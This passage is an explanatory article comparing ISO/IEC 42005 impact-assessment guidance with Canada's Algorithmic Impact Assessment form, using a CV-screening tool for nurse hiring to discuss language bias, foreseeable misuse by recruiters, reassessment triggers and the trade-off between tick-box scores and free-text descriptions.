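| Data information and quality | CVs and a list of diplomas; the tool misreads two-column CVs | What is the input data, where does it come from and who checks it? |
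| Algorithms and models | A scoring model trained on private clinics' hiring decisions | Which model is it, and why did the department choose it? |
| Geographical area and languages | Posts across Canada; CVs in English and French | None |
| Complexity and constraints of the environment | Connected to the personnel system; two recruiters for four rounds a year | Does the system connect to other IT systems? |
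| Directly affected parties | Applicants, including those who trained abroad | Which clients will suffer the most serious effects? |
| Other interested parties | Referees, patients and the nurses' union | Whom has the department consulted? |
| Failures and foreseeable misuse | A recruiter never opens the lower pages | Could malicious actors exploit the system? |

The ISO heading on languages could make a difference in Canada. If the provider trained the tool mostly on English CVs, French-speaking nurses may get lower scores. Departments have to publish their AIA in both official languages, but the form mentions language only as one example in a question about fairness testing. A department that wrote "English and French" under that heading would be more likely to ask the provider about French.

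The ISO standard's heading on misuse covers foreseeable misuse, which the Canadian form also largely misses. The final draft of January 2025 defines this as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from the readily predictable behaviour of intended users. For example, a recruiter with 400 CVs and a deadline might read only the first page of results, without any malicious intent.

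### Intended uses and interested parties

That draft also defines an *intended use* as one the system was designed for, and any other use as *unintended*. An unintended use can therefore be deliberate, as it would be if the department chose to use the CV tool to select nurses for promotion. Rintamäki and Pandit, by contrast, use "intended use" to mean what happens in one particular deployment. A deployer that fills in both kinds of document can avoid confusion by writing "what the provider designed it for" and "what we do with it" instead.

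An *interested party* is a person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected. This is broader than any of the earlier definitions of affected persons. It includes the nurse who gave up on the online form and somebody who only believes that the software rejected them. That person may be wrong, but the department still needs a way to answer the complaint. But the definition also covers the software company and its competitors, so the separate heading for directly affected parties is essential to stop a department from filling the section with its business partners.

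### When to assess again

The final draft has a more specific list of reasons for a new assessment than Article 27. An organisation should consider reassessment after a change in:

- the intended use or the users
- customers' expectations
- the system's data, type, complexity or performance
- the environment in which it operates
- the surrounding context, such as laws, contracts, interested parties or locations

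It should also assess the change before making it. For the CV tool, the department can do this only if its contract requires the provider to announce each retraining in advance.

Under the draft, an organisation should also consider whether to cover systems that work together in a single assessment. If the CV tool passes its shortlist to a second AI system that schedules and scores video interviews, a single assessment would probably be better, because an applicant whom the first tool underrates never reaches the second.

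### How it relates to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI as a whole, while ISO/IEC 42005 covers a system's effects on people. ISO presents the two as complementary, and an annex to ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to use them together. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 suggests using finished assessments in management reviews.

AI Cards had to rely on ISO risk guidance that does not centre on harm to people. ISO/IEC 42005 fills that gap by defining an impact assessment by its concern with individuals, groups and societies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a provider has described its systems in this way, so a deployer should ask for the assessment itself.

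### Scores and descriptions

Canada's tick-box answers make systems easy to compare. A journalist could download the JSON files and list every system whose department ticked "difficult to reverse". If departments answered in their own words, someone would have to read each description and decide whether, for example, "candidates may reapply next year" means "difficult to reverse".

Comparing the scores themselves across years is riskier, because the form has changed. The version on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page in 2024 had 51 risk questions and 34 on safeguards, while the current one has 65 and 41, so a score of 30 points can mean different things in different years. The scoring rules have changed too, and the officials in charge call the AIA a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum. These changes have probably improved the form, but a fall in the average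 score could be due to new questions as easily as to safer systems.

ISO leaves much more to the organisation, which sets its own thresholds for sensitive uses and its own impact scales. Two employers with the same CV tool could both follow the guidance and reach different conclusions about whether it needs a full assessment. Under the final draft, an organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems should document what it means by that. An auditor can then check the organisation's decisions against its definition, though a company could still comply with a threshold that is too high.

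Open descriptions are hard to check automatically, but they are not always harder to check in person than tick-box answers. A visitor to the office could confirm or refute the claim "A second recruiter reads 30 low-scoring CVs in each round" in an hour, whereas nobody could disprove a tick beside "moderate impact", even though software can easily count it. An answer must state a concrete fact to be checkable, and departments completing Canada's form provide such facts mostly in the text fields that do not affect the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to be ready to provide supporting documents, which a reviewer can use to check their answers.

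A deployer outside Canada can borrow from both without adopting either. They can write the first draft using the free ISO headings, which are particularly helpful on languages, surroundings and misuse, and then use the Canadian questions to find what the draft has missed about justification, exclusion and recourse. This order is better because someone who starts with the questionnaire soon notices which answers worsen the score, and may describe the system in a way that avoids them.
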